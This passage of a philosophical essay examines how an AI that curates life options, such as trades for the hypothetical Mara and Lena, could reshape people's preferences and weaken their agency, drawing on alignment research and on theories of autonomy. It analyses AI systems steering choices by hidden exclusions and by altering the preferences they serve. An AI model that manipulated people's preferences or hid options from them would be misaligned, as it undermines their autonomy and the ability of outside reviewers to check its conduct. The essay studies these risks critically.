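The third premise, that Mara acts on her own reasons, is plausible if she first sees the list at thirty, but much less plausible if the AI has been choosing what she sees all her life.

The AI could change her preferences without intending to. Villiger reports Sharadin's observation that a system can predict preferences more accurately either by learning what people like or by changing what they like until its predictions come true. Someone who keeps watching the films a service recommends may come to like that kind of film, since people tend to grow fond of what they see often.

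An AI's accuracy in predicting someone's taste doesn't show whether it learned that taste or changed it. Suppose Mara's taste differs from the AI's prediction, and each year what the AI shows her moves her taste across a tenth of the remaining gap. If the AI also corrects its prediction by three tenths of the gap each year, they will meet a quarter of the way from her original taste to its original prediction. If it corrects by one tenth, they will meet halfway, and if it never corrects itself, her taste will move the whole way. In each case, the AI ends up predicting her taste almost perfectly. We would need a record of what she liked at the beginning to know how far her taste had moved, and no such record could exist for Lena, who grew up with the AI's list.

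The Cosmos Institute also fears that people's judgment will weaken. Mill thought that mental and moral powers improve only with use. Someone who lets an engine pick her car may get a better car, but she gets no practice in weighing options. After ten years of this she could still overrule the engine, but she might no longer be able to do so sensibly. The better the engine performs, the more reasonable it becomes to defer to it. The Institute's essay raises a second problem, which is who decides what counts as a bias. To correct Mara towards what she would want with full information and no biases, the engine needs a model of that better-informed Mara, which she didn't create herself.

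The evidence for lost judgement is still indirect. The essay cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which school students with ChatGPT did 48 per cent better on practice work but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. This is a good reason to expect people to lose skills they hand over, but the students handed over the work itself, whereas someone with a list of five trades still has to compare them. The worry applies more to an AI that recommends one trade, even if it leaves all two hundred open, than to one that removes ten dangerous trades and lets people choose among the rest.

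In *Benevolent AI Is a Bad Idea*, Perry (2023), a psychology researcher and executive coach, objects to the aim of building a benevolent AI. She argues that what people call their values depends heavily on their experience and culture, so anyone who thinks they fully understand their own values will surprise themselves in a new enough environment. She thinks the wish for an AI that knows our values and makes the important decisions for us comes from a belief that humans are too stupid or too bad to decide for themselves. She argues that projects built on that belief will reduce people's agency, whether or not anyone intends it.

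Perry sees agency as the ability to think new thoughts and generate new possibilities. She describes someone who keeps seeking out harsh friends to win a parent's love by proxy. Kind people have offered this person friendship for years, and others have said to find better friends, but neither helps until the person sees the pattern. So a person may be unable to consider an option that is open to them, even after someone points it out. This is a problem for any attempt to measure agency by the length or quality of a list of options, including the fairer lists that critics of Mara's AI would like.

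Perry bases her account on her own work with people's beliefs and decisions, not on measurements. She is less opposed to benevolence than her title suggests. Her example of a good AI is a diary that asks an unhappy young man questions until he recognises a pattern in his moods. Whoever built it would presumably have meant well, but the diary doesn't decide what is good for him or remove any options. Koralus also wants AI to ask Socratic questions instead of steering people towards answers. Choosing the questions still directs a person's attention, so this kind of help reduces a designer's influence without ending it.

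### Systems that change the preferences they serve

Researchers on AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people want or what is good for them, have studied these worries formally. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argued that an AI can do what people intend, tell them the truth and never coerce them, and still leave them with less and less control over their lives. They simulated simple environments in which a program recommended actions and learned from the results how good each action was. A chance bias in the early recommendations could grow, and people's range of choices narrowed. When the program could also affect people's values, it changed them drastically, even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on those values.

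An assistant could stop offering a good option because of chance. Suppose it suggests hobbies to Mara, and five would suit her equally well. She tries each once. Pottery goes badly because she has a cold, so the assistant gives it a low score. From then on it recommends whichever hobby has the highest score. The scores of the hobbies she keeps trying become more accurate, but pottery's stays too low because she never tries it again. The assistant has been helpful and truthful every time, yet she has lost an option that was as good as the others.

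Simulations like these show what follows from assumptions about how people respond, but they don't measure how strongly real people respond. Mitelut and colleagues suggest fixed limits on an AI's influence over people's values, and they want designers to treat people's agency as a separate goal from giving them what they want. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge how much agency people are keeping. That would put the AI in the position Mara's designer is already in, judging a list of options it drew up itself.

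Another difficulty is deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Kanwal and Tran's *Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a model by Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024) in which an AI's actions can alter the preferences by which people will later judge it. Existing training methods implicitly favour preferences from different times. Inferring what people want from demonstrations favours their early preferences, while training on their ratings after the fact favours later ones.

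Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might have. Suppose Mara valued diving at 10 and teaching at 6, then adapted until she valued diving at only 3 and teaching still at 6. She will dive if the AI does nothing and teach if it withholds diving. Withholding diving is worse by her early preferences (6 against 10) and better by her later ones (6 against 3), so the rule forbids it.

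This protects her well, but Kanwal and Tran point out that such a rule would often recommend doing nothing. It also works only if it is clear what counts as doing nothing. An AI that must allocate a limited number of training places has no neutral option, since every allocation helps shape what somebody will want.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose aligning AI with standards that suit its social role instead of with people's preferences. Everyone affected should negotiate and agree on these standards. An AI that allocates training might then have to explain its refusals and hear appeals, as a good public official would, even if people were content without explanations or appeals. The standards would not depend on Mara's liking for carpentry, but they would depend on the people who negotiate them, and people who have lived under the list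 for generations may ask for too little.

Kanwal and Tran accept that any system people use regularly will influence what they want. They try to say which influence is acceptable. In their model, *x* is the state of the world, *θ* the person's preferences, *b* her beliefs, *a* what the AI does and *m* how it presents things to her, including how it frames her options. All of these help to determine what comes next:

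(*x*, *θ*, *b*) at time *t* + 1 ~ *P*( · | *x*, *θ*, *b*, *a*, *m* at time *t*).

The AI should try to improve the person's well-being over her whole life, within several constraints. One is coherence. If *D* measures how far her momentary wants, goals, commitments and values conflict at each time, then the sum of all the conflict, with later conflict possibly counting for less, must stay below a limit:

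Σₜ *γ*ᵗ *D*(*θ*ₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ *ε*, where *s*ₜ is her situation at time *t* and *γ* is at most 1.

Another constraint is reflective endorsement. When the person looks back with the preferences she has at the end, she must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.

These two constraints would do little to protect Lena. If the AI had shaped her wants completely, they would never conflict and she would look back at the end without regret, so she would score better than Mara, who half gave up diving and still thinks about it at night. Kanwal and Tran also want preferences to rest on good information, limits on manipulation, and people who remain capable under uncertainty, so protecting Lena would depend on these requirements. A limit on how far the AI may shift someone's preferences would help Mara, but it must be measured from a starting point, which is hard to identify for someone the AI has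 influenced since birth.

### Five ways to vary the list

Most accounts of autonomy imply that how the AI made the list matters, but they differ on which features matter. The table compares two versions of each feature. None of these five philosophers wrote about such cases, so the entries are what their accounts seem to imply. "Better" means less damaging to Mara's autonomy or, for Nussbaum, to her capabilities.

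| Feature of the list | Elster | Colburn | Nussbaum | Raz | Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions disclosed or hidden | Mixed | Depends on whether her reasons would survive the truth | Disclosed is better | Disclosed is better | Disclosed is better, but not enough |
| Reasons given or withheld | Given is better | Given is better, if they are true | Given is better | Depends on how good the reasons are | Given is better only if she can contest them |
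| Harmful options removed or only the best kept | Removing harmful ones is better | No difference in itself | Either, above the threshold | Removing harmful ones is better | No difference |
| Additions allowed or not | Allowed is better | Little difference | Allowed is better | Allowed is better | Allowed is much better, if the AI can't cancel the right |
| Fixed in advance or fitted to steer her choice | No difference while her wants stay the same | No difference while her wants stay the same | Fixed is better | Fixed is better | Fixed is better only if the AI can't change it at will |

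Disclosure has a drawback on Elster's account, since Mara will belittle diving only if she knows she is missing it. But it also lets her adjust deliberately, which Elster approves of. For Colburn, it matters only whether her reasons for liking carpentry would hold up if she knew the truth. Nussbaum and Raz have simpler reasons to prefer disclosure, since nobody can plan her life critically when most of its possibilities are hidden from her, and hiding them to direct her is manipulation. Pettit would add that people can't challenge an exclusion they don't know about.

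If the AI tells her that diving would be fatal because of her heart defect, she can learn from that and give up diving on the merits, while still thinking it a fine occupation. If it says nothing, all she knows against diving is that she can't have it. A false reason is worse than none by Colburn's standard, because her view of diving would then depend on her not finding out that the reason was false. Raz would ask whether the reason justifies the interference, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the AI mentions it. On Pettit's view, a master still dominates people when he explains his orders to them.

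Removing harmful options leaves most of the original two hundred, while keeping only the best leaves a handful. Elster has more reason to suspect the preferences of people given the short list. Raz can accept removing morally bad options, but less easily removing good ones because the AI thinks others are better. On his view, a person makes her life partly by choosing between good things, and someone offered only the designer's favourites has lost much of that choice, even if her range is still adequate. The two policies are harder to tell apart in practice, because a designer who cares enough about small risks can call almost anything harmful. Nussbaum would judge both lists by whether they let people reach the threshold for every capability she names. Colburn is concerned with hidden influence and Pettit with unchecked power, and both can occur with either list.

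On most of these accounts, a right to add options helps Mara most. She can then choose anything she has heard of, so she has no unavailable options to disparage. The right also gives her some control over her circumstances. But if she may add anything, the list is only a suggestion and the AI isn't restricting her. If there are exceptions, such as trades that endanger other people, someone has to decide what they are, and on Pettit's view it should not be the AI alone.

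The last row matters most for an AI, because accurate prediction makes steering easy. Elster and Colburn have least to say about this case, because both are concerned with where a person's wants come from, and a list designed to steer Mara into carpentry can leave all her wants unchanged. Raz's condition of independence covers it directly, since the AI would be using her own preferences to direct her without her knowledge. Nussbaum can object that planning one's life has little point if the result would be the same whatever one planned. For Pettit, fixing the list constrains the AI only if somebody else can hold the AI to it.

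I would give this row more weight than the table suggests. Elster and Colburn ask whether a person's wants are her own, and in this case Mara's are. But a person decides how to live only if her wants also affect how she lives.

### People born under the list

If nearly everyone in Lena's town grows up content with the AI's five trades, the AI might cite this as proof that it chose well.

Contentment would be good evidence that a list of options is good only if far fewer people were content with bad lists. Suppose that 95 per cent of people are content with a good list, and that 90 per cent of those who grow up with a bad one are content too. Someone who thought the list equally likely to be good or bad, and then met one contented person, should put the chance that it is good at 51 per cent. If the person was discontented, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Surveying the whole town would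 help only if we already knew what share of people are content under each kind of list, which we could learn only by telling good lists from bad ones some other way.

We could learn more by comparing Lena's town with a second one, where the AI offers five different but equally good trades and people love them just as much. If each town finds the other's trades dull, much of what people like comes from the lists they were given, and their contentment doesn't show that the AI chose well for either town. If many people in both towns tried all ten trades and preferred the same few, those trades would have something in their favour besides familiarity.

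Other evidence could come from people who have had more than one list to choose from. The AI could open all two hundred trades to adults chosen by lottery, as in the experiment suggested for college students, and help them try a few. If many left their old trades for good, that would count against the original five. If most went back, it would count somewhat in their favour, though people may simply return to what they know. It would help to study the young separately, because they have less to give up.

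We could look at what people can do as well as what they like. Someone could show Lena a trade she has never heard of and see whether she asks sensible questions about it. If adults in her town can't compare unfamiliar lives, the list has deprived them of something Mill and Nussbaum care about. If nobody ever asked for a sixth trade, that would be informative too, because people with active imaginations usually want something that isn't on offer.

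The AI's conduct is evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's adapted preferences. Its records might show whether it drew up the list before or after predicting what people would choose, what it left out and why, and whether it changed the list in response to objections. Someone other than the AI would have to examine these records and run the trials. If the same system drew up the options, taught the children and wrote the survey, its report would have little independent value.

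Any of these inquiries would also change the people they studied. Kanwal and Tran note that asking people what they prefer shapes their preferences, and Lena can't consider two hundred trades and still be someone who has heard of only five. A considerate designer might hesitate to unsettle her just to gather evidence. But if the AI never tells her about the other trades because it wants to protect her peace of mind, it would have the same reason to keep quiet if her list were bad, and nobody would find out whether her list was good or bad.
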